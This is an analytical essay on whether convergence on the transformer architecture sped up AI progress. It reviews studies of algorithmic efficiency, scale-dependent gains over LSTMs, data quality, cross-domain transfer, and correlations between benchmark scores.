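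Abernathy and Utterback relied on industrial case histories, while in 1990 Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman tested a related model on long records from the cement, glass and minicomputer industries. In their model, a breakthrough starts a period of competing designs, one of them becomes the standard, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. They found that the original version of the breakthrough never became the standard. Language models fit this part of the pattern well, since the common design of 2023 differs from the transformer of 2017 in many details.

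But the theory is about the size and kind of improvements, and small ones can add up to exponential growth, as they did under Moore's law. Eth and Davidson cite a doubling of AI training efficiency every eight months, over a period that includes years when the basic architecture stayed the same. Cheaper production can also lead to a better product in AI, because a lab can spend the savings on a bigger model, while a car maker that cuts its costs does not get a faster car. The analogy with older industries therefore probably understates what refinements can do in AI.

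### Why a community might settle too early

James March's 1991 paper on exploration (trying things with uncertain and distant rewards) and exploitation (improving what one already knows how to do) describes a different risk. March simulated an organisation whose members learn from a shared set of beliefs, which is in turn updated from the best-informed members. If everyone adopts the shared beliefs quickly, the members soon agree and have nothing left to learn from each other, even where they are all wrong. If members learn more slowly, they disagree for longer, and the organisation often ends up with more accurate beliefs.

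March's result comes from a simulation, but machine learning offers some related evidence. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) traced the careers of more than 5,000 researchers around 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet led much of the field to adopt deep learning. Those who had been successful before the change adapted more slowly. Researchers who stuck to their old subjects published more papers, but after 2012 their work had less citation impact. So a researcher who wants steady output has a reason to keep exploiting. The field still changed course while its established figures were active, which suggests that their caution could not hold it back for long.

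The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled how communication between scientists can make a community settle on a method too early. In his model, each scientist uses whichever of two methods looks better so far and shares the results with some of the others. If everyone shares with everyone, unlucky early results can make them all drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

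A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose ten teams each test a new method ten times. The method works 55% of the time, but the teams will abandon it if it succeeds in fewer than half of their trials. If they pool their results, there is about a 13% chance that all ten abandon it together. If they judge separately, each team has a 26% chance of abandoning it, but the chance that all of them do is less than one in half a million. However, two or three teams will usually end up with the worse method.

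Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) later found that limited communication helps only under fairly narrow conditions, mainly when the methods are hard to tell apart and there are few scientists or little data. If the new method in the example worked 70% of the time, pooling would almost never lead the teams to reject it. For AI, this suggests that early agreement would not lead researchers to reject a clearly better architecture. The risk is greater for one that is only slightly better, or that becomes better only after expensive large-scale training.

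Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied whether large fields become stuck, using 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 241 subjects. In fields that publish more papers, the most-cited works hold their positions for longer and new papers are less likely to become widely known. Chu and Evans suggest that readers and reviewers who cannot keep up fall back on familiar ideas and judge new work by its relation to them. AI is large enough for this to happen, since by the first half of 2020 it made up a fifth of everything posted to arXiv.

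Evidence from AI conferences does not fit this pattern neatly. Diffusion grew from an obscure topic into a major one within a few years, while the number of papers was rising very quickly, so new topics can still become prominent in a huge field. A new architecture may face more resistance than a new topic, but Chu and Evans measured citations, and researchers can keep citing the same old paper while their systems improve rapidly.

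### Would researchers switch to something better?

In 2020 Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Her evidence is historical. Researchers developed key parts of deep learning decades before it became practical, and it took off in the 2010s partly because graphics chips made for video games happened to suit it. The transformer also benefited from suiting these chips.

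Success then attracts more investment in chips and code for the winning idea, which makes it harder for other ideas to compete. Klinger and colleagues give nuclear power as an older example, in which early military demand favoured a reactor design less suitable for civilian use. We can't observe how AI would have developed with different chips, so nobody knows which ideas lost out by chance or how good they would have been.

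One reply is that AI labs compete fiercely and would quickly adopt a better architecture. Language research has made such a switch before. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used a language model to classify abstracts from 2013 to 2022 by network type. Recurrent networks peaked at 43% of papers in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while transformers went from zero to 47%. In a separate check of about 100 abstracts, two human readers mostly agreed on which papers relied on recurrence.

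The switch to the transformer is good evidence that researchers will abandon a dominant design within a few years. But the transformer was easy to adopt because it gave better results and ran better on chips that people already owned. An architecture that needed new chips, or that outperformed the transformer only at a scale costing hundreds of millions of dollars, would be much harder to adopt.

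Someone also has to develop an alternative before others can switch to it. Klinger and colleagues describe a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and developing a weaker alternative. The alternative might be valuable to everyone later, but its developers cannot expect to collect most of that value, so too few people work on it. Competition between labs does not solve this and may make it worse, because each lab needs results soon. Some diversity is of little use, though. Klinger and colleagues note that diversity may partly reflect inertia, or academics who lack the skills and computers for the best methods.

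### Researchers who think the field is too narrow

Several well-known researchers believe the concentration is already slowing progress. Llion Jones, a co-author of the transformer paper and co-founder of Sakana AI, said in October 2025 that he was sick of transformers and would spend much less time on them. He thinks money and competition have pushed researchers towards safe projects. He recalls that before 2017, people worked hard on small improvements to recurrent networks, and the transformer then made much of that work irrelevant. He worries that the same will happen to current refinements.

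His example is a fair warning, but it also shows how refinements can lead to a breakthrough. Attention first became prominent in 2014 as an addition to recurrent translation networks. The transformer kept attention and removed the recurrence, so its central part came from work on the older design.

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning puzzles for AI, said in 2024 that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years. He thought its success had led other labs to stop publishing their best research and had drawn attention and money away from everything except large language models. He argued that these models mainly reuse patterns from their training data and adapt poorly to new problems, and he favours combining neural networks with a search for short programs. But at the end of that year, he called the results of OpenAI's o3, a language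 model trained to reason, a genuine advance in adapting to new tasks. Research concentrated on language models could evidently still make progress on the weakness he cared about.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, divides the recent past into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Scaling appealed to companies because it was a low-risk way to turn money into better models, so they all did much the same thing. In November 2025 he said the field was returning to an "age of research", with far bigger computers than before. He thinks models still generalise much worse than people and that another hundredfold increase in scale would not by itself fix this, though he does not claim that the solution must come from a different architecture.

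Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years and left to start his own company, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence by learning to predict text one token at a time. He wants systems that learn how the world works by predicting abstract descriptions of what will happen next. His group at Meta built such systems for images and video, and they also use transformers. If he is right, the training method would have to change, but the architecture could stay the same.

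None of the four has measured how much the concentration has slowed progress, and Chollet's figure of five to ten years is a personal estimate. There is no second AI field that stayed diverse to compare with this one. The weaker claim that present methods are running out of good improvements is easier to test, because if it is true, each gain should take more research effort than the one before.

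## Did progress speed up after language modelling adopted the transformer?

Language modelling is a good place to look for a speed-up, because it adopted the transformer early and researchers have tested models on the same few texts since before 2017. But training runs also grew enormously over those years, so the fall in losses reflects both better methods and more compute. Only the part due to better methods bears on whether convergence helped.

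### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers separate the two by estimating the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If an old method needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 4. If a further improvement with a gain of 3 works equally well on top of the new method, the total gain is 12. Because gains multiply, researchers usually calculate each improvement's share using logarithms. The gain of 4 then accounts for ln 4 / ln 12, or 56%, of the total, and the gain of 3 for the other 44%.

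The example assumes that gains multiply and that a method with a gain of 4 in a small run also has a gain of 4 in a huge one. Both assumptions are questionable, and much of the dispute over AI progress is about the second.

### The historical record

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. A little under half were transformers, and most of the rest were recurrent networks. The researchers started from a scaling law with separate terms for a model's parameters, N, and its training tokens, D:

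L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor on the loss. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year, so that a model from year Y behaves as though it had

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

parameters and tokens. Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. If models from 2022 reach a lower loss than models from 2016 with the same N and D, the fit puts the difference down to a and b.

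In Ho and colleagues' preferred version of their statistical model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They tried around 90 versions, and the ten best together gave a similar middle value but a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, but they point out that nothing in their data directly shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

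They also tested for a change of pace by letting the rate of progress change once, at the start of a chosen year, and repeated the test for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the chosen date every time, but only marginally except at the start of 2017, where the difference was large.

The dates don't fit very well with the transformer being the cause of that difference. Vaswani and colleagues published the design in June 2017, and the earliest transformer in the dataset built purely to predict the next token is from 2018. A cut at the start of 2018 should therefore show the effect too, but it shows only a slight increase. The data before 2017 are also sparse, and with five cut-off years to choose from, one may stand out by chance. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their test is too weak to rule out a smaller one.

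### How much did the transformer itself contribute?

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's effect separately by allowing transformers a fixed percentage reduction in loss. The best fit was a 4.6% reduction, equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a log scale, that is about a fifth of the progress since 2014, or nearly two years of progress.

Later work sometimes gives a much higher figure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60, above the top of the preprint's interval. The preprint mentions a gain of 61, but that comes from an older study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 translation system. The figure of 60 may be a mix-up with that older result.

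The model behind the 7.2 figure treats the transformer's benefit as a fixed percentage cut in loss. Such a cut is worth nearly the same compute gain at every scale, so the estimate rises only from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, the model would miss most of that growth and attribute it to general progress over time. Versions that let the scaling exponents change over the years fitted almost as well as the preferred one, so the historical data could not settle whether the advantage grows with scale.

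Inferring progress from the models labs happened to build has another problem. The fit assumes that all labs have equally good methods in a given year, but Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that labs choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If labs with better methods use less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overstates progress. If the labs with the best methods also have the most data, it understates progress.

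In controlled experiments, the exponent on data, β, is about 0.37, while in Ho and colleagues' fit it is about 0.04. Taken at face value, the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, so a halving that seemed to take eight months would take about six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on how labs allocated compute among methods. The obvious remedy is to run experiments in which the researcher decides how much compute each method gets.

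### Experiments on the individual components

Gundlach and colleagues took a very small modern transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of the older GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of the original position encoding | 1.44 |
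| RMSNorm before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, as the procedure for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Newer schedules for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

When the researchers undid four of the post-2017 changes together, the actual gain was 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate estimates. A different reading of the same experiments gives 2.7. The researchers attribute the gap to the parts of a design suiting one another. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so the swap would make the modern engine look more valuable than it is.

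The four changes include LLaMA's three components, so at this scale the details developers have converged on save somewhere between a quarter and two-thirds of the compute. They may help more in practice, because some of them also keep large training runs from breaking down, which this measure doesn't count.

The gain over older networks was also modest. The pre-transformer baseline was an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading kind of recurrent network. At a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer with all its improvements showed a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

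### Why the transformer's advantage grows with compute

Most of the missing gain may come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same web text. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to each:

- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)
- Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

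A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. The later refinements therefore made transformers slightly better at every scale, while switching from the LSTM to the transformer changed how much a model gains from additional compute.

Ten times the compute cuts the transformer's remaining loss by about 19% and the LSTM's by only 14%. To get the same 19%, the LSTM needs over twenty times the compute. So each time the transformer's budget grows tenfold, its advantage more than doubles. In general, if the exponents are α for the old method and β for the new one, the gain G depends on the new method's compute as

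G(C) ∝ C^(β/α − 1)

The gain is constant if the two methods have equal exponents, because the power is then zero, as in the simple example at the start. If the new method has a larger exponent, the gain keeps growing as compute grows. It was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Based on the fitted curves, it would be about 77 at the compute typical of 2017.

A change in how labs split their compute between model size and training data also mattered more at larger scales. Under the recipe from Kaplan and colleagues, a lab with ten times the compute would make its model 5.4 times as big and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that the lab should increase both by the same factor, about 3.2. The older recipe works nearly as well at the small scales where Kaplan and colleagues tested it, but falls further behind as compute grows.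 Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching recipes using published scaling laws. They assumed that labs had followed each recipe in turn, and it is unclear how many did.

They then extended all of this to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute typical of notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Size at 2023 compute | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer, sized as Kaplan and colleagues advised | 352 | 72% |
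| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including an assumed 2 for mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

The transformer and the rebalancing together make up 88% of the total. The transformer alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the progress in this decomposition, compared with about a fifth in Ho and colleagues' estimate.

The total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. The comparison is slightly uneven because Gundlach and colleagues treat 22,000 as the gain since 2012, whereas Ho and colleagues gave it as the gain since 2014.

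### Exponential progress without new inventions

If gains depend on scale, the measured speed of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers of one fixed design, increasing the compute for each new model in line with the historical trend of about 4.1 times a year. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary "dense" transformers, which send every token through the whole network.

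The table follows such a lab for three years, with an invented starting gain of 1,000 over the LSTM.

| Year | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 4,330 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. A lab that had stayed with LSTMs would fall further behind every year, so the growing gain is real. But nobody in the example discovers anything after year 0, and without the additional compute the LSTM column would stay at 1,000. Efficiency can therefore grow exponentially with no new ideas after the first, as long as training runs keep getting bigger.

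*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual model, in which capability is algorithmic quality A times training compute T, with

capability = min(A, T) · T

In this model, better algorithms help only while A is below T. If T stops growing, capability can't exceed T², however many algorithms people invent. The real world is presumably between the two models.

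The gain from better algorithms also depends on the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone training a model with 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained only a factor of 20 from them, less than the factor of 32 that ten years of Moore's law would provide. Those who could afford the largest training runs gained factors in the thousands.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The weakest part of this argument is how far it extrapolates. The experiments used up to roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 figure, and the models were very poor. A loss of 5.3 means giving the correct next token a probability of about half a percent. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, calls an earlier version of the extrapolation heroic and adds that the pattern might change at larger scales.

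Small errors in the exponents also change the total gain a lot at this distance. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still agreeing at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress across that range, so the conclusion about where the progress came from is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

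The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years working out how best to scale transformers but never did the same for LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers probably have a bigger advantage on long texts.

Earlier studies had mixed results too. Some found that architecture made little difference to scaling exponents, while one on speech found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues did for text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that Gundlach and colleagues showed the bias towards large scales "conclusively", which seems too strong. Their experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with compute over the range they tested, but much weaker evidence of how large it was in 2023.

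### Higher estimates for recent years

Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023, leave out reinforcement learning, and take their figures for data from other studies. Estimates that extend to 2025 and include at least some of these gains are mostly higher. In their *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues measured how fast the capability score rises with compute within a family of Llama models that share a training recipe. They attributed any improvement that compute could not explain to better algorithms and data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The estimate depended heavily on which family they used, since Llama 2 implied a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20.

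The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate still, a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, including post-training. "Catch-up" progress means how much less compute a later model needs to reach a level that another model has already reached. Epoch AI estimates a factor of about 10 a year for all training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and acknowledges that the evidence is shaky.

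Comparing these figures with the older estimate of about 3 a year doesn't show that progress has sped up, because the older figure covers pretraining alone and uses a different method. Newer models can also learn from the output of a stronger "teacher" model, a technique called distillation, and the usual estimates leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, a result that depended on having the teacher.

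Agreement between estimates can mislead for similar reasons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but argues that they measure quite different things and that one of them measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

Any speed-up after 2023 would have begun six years after the transformer appeared, so reasoning training and better data would be more natural explanations than convergence on an architecture.

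### Better data

Epoch AI doubts that better architectures explain such fast progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a factor of 10 a year would make the newer model nearly a million times as efficient. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI considers better data the other main candidate besides scale, drawing on Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

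Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) later tested this by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. All the recipes were transformers, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from pages linked on Reddit to large web scrapes filtered by a trained classifier.

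Better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold over the six years, or 51% a year. Better recipes raised it 3.7-fold, or 24% a year, which doubles efficiency only about once every three years. The recipe gain includes all the published work on architecture, optimizers and settings from those years, as far as these recipes represent it.

Patel and Han consider the two kinds of gain mostly independent, but their own figures suggest a fair amount of overlap. If the gains were fully independent, the separate factors of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to 44. Instead, the newest recipe on the newest data improved on the 2019 pair by 57% a year, a total factor of only about 15. As with Gundlach and colleagues' components, combining separately measured improvements would overstate the total gain.

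The result might look different for large models. Small models have little capacity and benefit a lot from careful filtering, while a big model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think that new recipes mainly helped by making huge runs possible, because they prevented the instabilities and memory problems that come with size. Their experiments were too small to show this, used only easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, and did not cover synthetic data.

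If the result does hold at larger scales, the gains may only last so long, because most of the datasets were different selections from the same scrape of the web, and people can only filter a fixed stock of text so much. In 2025, Millidge saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more again, including larger changes to attention at DeepSeek and a new optimizer called Muon.

### What kind of speed-up was it?

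If the comparison with LSTMs is roughly right, the transformer sped up language modelling, and more lastingly than pooling would, since the burst from pooling would probably fade. With a larger scaling exponent, every increase in compute reduces the remaining loss by more, so the benefit continues for as long as compute keeps growing. If compute grows steadily, the remaining loss falls at a faster constant percentage rate, so its line on a logarithmic chart bends once and is then straight.

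Sharing the transformer across fields had little to do with this steeper slope, however, since language researchers would have got it even if nobody in vision or speech had ever used the architecture. The slope is evidence that the transformer was good, but only weak evidence about whether sharing an architecture across fields helps. After language researchers adopted the transformer, most published changes to its design were small refinements.

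This also affects the feedback loop in which AI systems do the research. If growing compute produced much of the progress, the estimates of returns to software research overstate how much researchers contributed. Epoch AI thinks this makes runaway software progress on a fixed stock of chips less likely, although its higher estimate of the speed of progress is a reason to think it more likely. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious. It treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against projecting past progress forward, and finds it plausible to use scale dependence to argue either for or against runaway progress.

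Automated researchers with a fixed amount of compute could still look for another architecture that improves faster with scale, but they might have trouble recognising it. The transformer was already ahead of the LSTM in very small runs, but a successor could start out behind the transformer and overtake it only at a scale that few people can afford to test.

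## Do advances in one area or laboratory carry over to the others?

The pooling model depended on t, the share of one field's gain that reaches the others, but its values for t were assumptions. Gains can carry over in different ways. Researchers can take an architecture from one field and use it in another, a model can get better at one task by training on a different one, and a lab can copy a rival's method. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, a field could adopt the transformer and then gain nothing from later advances in language modelling.

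### Moving the architecture to other fields

The transformer architecture carried over from language to computer vision. Quanta Magazine reports that Alexey Dosovitskiy, then at Google Brain, was working on scaling up convolutional networks when he saw transformers take over nearly every language task and wondered whether they would work on images. His group presented the vision transformer in May 2021, almost four years after the original transformer, with only minor changes to the design. By early 2022, purely convolutional networks barely made the top ten on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification.

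It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the architecture. In the group's experiments, vision transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images, and did better only with far more data. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind pretrained convolutional networks with about as much compute as large vision transformers had used, and got about the same accuracy. Computer vision may therefore have gained more from bigger training runs than from self-attention.

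AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, also has transformer components. But its developers had to add a good deal that language models don't need, such as steps that help keep the estimated distances between parts of a protein geometrically consistent, and they relied on decades of laboratory measurements. A better chatbot does not make AlphaFold more accurate, so most later gains in biology still have to come from work in biology.

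A borrowed architecture may also leave unchanged how quickly a field's models improve with scale. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier experiments showing that a scaling law's exponents depend mainly on the task and the data. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with LSTMs is an exception. If the rule still holds in vision and biology, adopting the transformer gave those fields a one-time gain.

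### Training on several kinds of data at once

Advances would carry over more automatically if one model could learn from every area's data. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, with more than 250 training runs on seven kinds of data: text, code, images, captioned images, speech, transcribed speech and molecules written as strings of symbols. Their models had between 8 million and 30 billion parameters.

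They first trained models on each kind of data separately, using the same architecture and training procedure. The exponent on model size was 0.37 for code and 0.13 for images, so doubling the parameters removes about 23% of the size-dependent part of the loss for code but only 9% for images.

They then trained models on pairs, with half the tokens from each kind of data, and fitted the formula

L = ½(L₁ + L₂) − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

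L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models, and N and D are again parameters and tokens, with D counting both kinds of data. C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms represent competition for a limited network and limited training. If C is larger than these terms, the combined model beats the separate ones, and if it is smaller, adding the second kind of data makes performance worse.

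For speech and text, the fitted formula predicted that the break-even point requiring the least compute was at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Training at that point takes roughly 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly twice Gato's training compute. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model slightly above that size, and it outperformed the separate speech and text models.

The successful prediction at a new scale is good evidence, but only for speech and text. The researchers fitted seven of the 21 possible pairs and tested only this one at 30 billion parameters. The formula also treats C as a constant while the competition terms shrink, which implies that any pair with a positive C eventually benefits. The general conclusion that scale turns competition into mutual help is therefore partly an assumption. Later work has not fully settled the question either. *Paired Multimodal Scaling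 Laws* notes that several studies added plain text to captioned images, which changed both the amount of data and the share in matched pairs.

Robotics is a more practical test, because data from any one robot is scarce. In the 2023 Open X-Embodiment project, researchers from 21 institutions pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Where a lab had only a small dataset, a network trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the lab's own method. Where the lab had a lot of data, the same network did no better than one trained on that lab's robot alone, and only a much larger network benefited from the pooled data.

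One of the project's experiments comes close to showing transfer directly. The researchers tested a Google robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's recordings. It succeeded 27% of the time without the pooled data, 76% with it, and 43% when the pooled data left out the other robot's recordings. But the pooled data made almost no difference when the robot faced unfamiliar objects and backgrounds.

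In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence went further with π0.5, a model that controls mobile robots in homes. About 98% of the examples in its first phase of training came from other sources, including other robots and the web, but the robots could still tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data.

So other people's data seems to help most when a field has little of its own and can use a large model. This suggests that t is higher for lagging fields than for leading ones. If so, pooling would do more to help the lagging fields catch up than to speed up the leaders.

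### Does practice in mathematics improve other abilities?

Within language models, the main question is whether training on one skill improves the others. Mathematics is a convenient test because a program can check the answers and labs have put a lot of effort into it. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a public model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. They trained one version to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the right answer. The table gives some of their results, in per cent.

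| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Training by imitation and training by reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model at mathematics, but imitation made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Reinforcement learning avoided these losses and brought some gains outside mathematics. A survey of more than 20 public reasoning models found a similar difference. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning changed the model less. It mainly shifted the use of logical words such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation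 also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. With reinforcement learning, the figure for other reasoning tasks is about 80%, but most of that comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the figure would be about 15%. Training by imitation raised the planning score just as much, so the low starting score may also mean that the untuned model often failed to give its answer in the right form.

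It is also uncertain how much the models learned from the mathematics. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues gave an older Qwen model random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards mostly failed to improve other model families. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from bringing out behaviors that Qwen models had learned in pretraining.

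A 2025 experiment by Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues also supports this reading. They applied reinforcement learning in six areas. The models improved readily in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, when trained on other areas. The models needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer in that data. Transfer seems to work well between skills a model has already partly learned, so what looks like a spillover from mathematics may depend on earlier pretraining on broad data.

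### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that are good at one thing are generally good at others, as we would expect if advances spread widely. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the scores of 77 language models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. One such sum captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three together captured about 97%.

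Other studies have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which draws on a more varied set of benchmarks, found that one factor explains about half. Epoch AI also compared the rankings of models on pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds, so a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in programming almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

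The common factor is useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues could predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent from simpler tests and the results of much weaker models. But a common factor does not show that progress in one skill causes progress in another. Within each family of models, the factor they found rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A lab that doubles its compute may therefore improve at mathematics and programming at the same time, even if neither skill helps the other.

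Release dates can have the same effect. Suppose two abilities are unrelated, but labs work on both, and average scores on each rise by 20 points a year. Individual models' scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 8 points, independently on the two tests. Among models spread evenly over three years, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.82. Among models from the same six months, it will be only 0.12.

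Some researchers have tried to remove these effects. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, controlled for the number of parameters, and the average correlation between 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, controlled for release date in a sample of recent models, and the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Much of the correlation remains in both cases, though the adjustments are imperfect. Models with the same number of parameters can still differ in how much data they were trained on. Controlling for date can also remove genuine shared progress, because a new method that improved every ability at once would contribute to the time trend.

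What remains might still reflect deliberate work on every skill. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers train for each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

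A small second component in the same data gives some support to the contingent view. Models score high on it when they do well at agentic tasks but less well at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. *Rosetta Stone*, by Ho and colleagues, reports a similar pattern. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming test and worse on a test of working out where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If skill at programming carried over fully, Anthropic's focus on it would not produce this uneven pattern. However, the component is only borderline significant, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is probably better evidence for the contingent view.

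Reasoning training may have weakened the common factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that this factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. He acknowledges that the second figure is based on only four models, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

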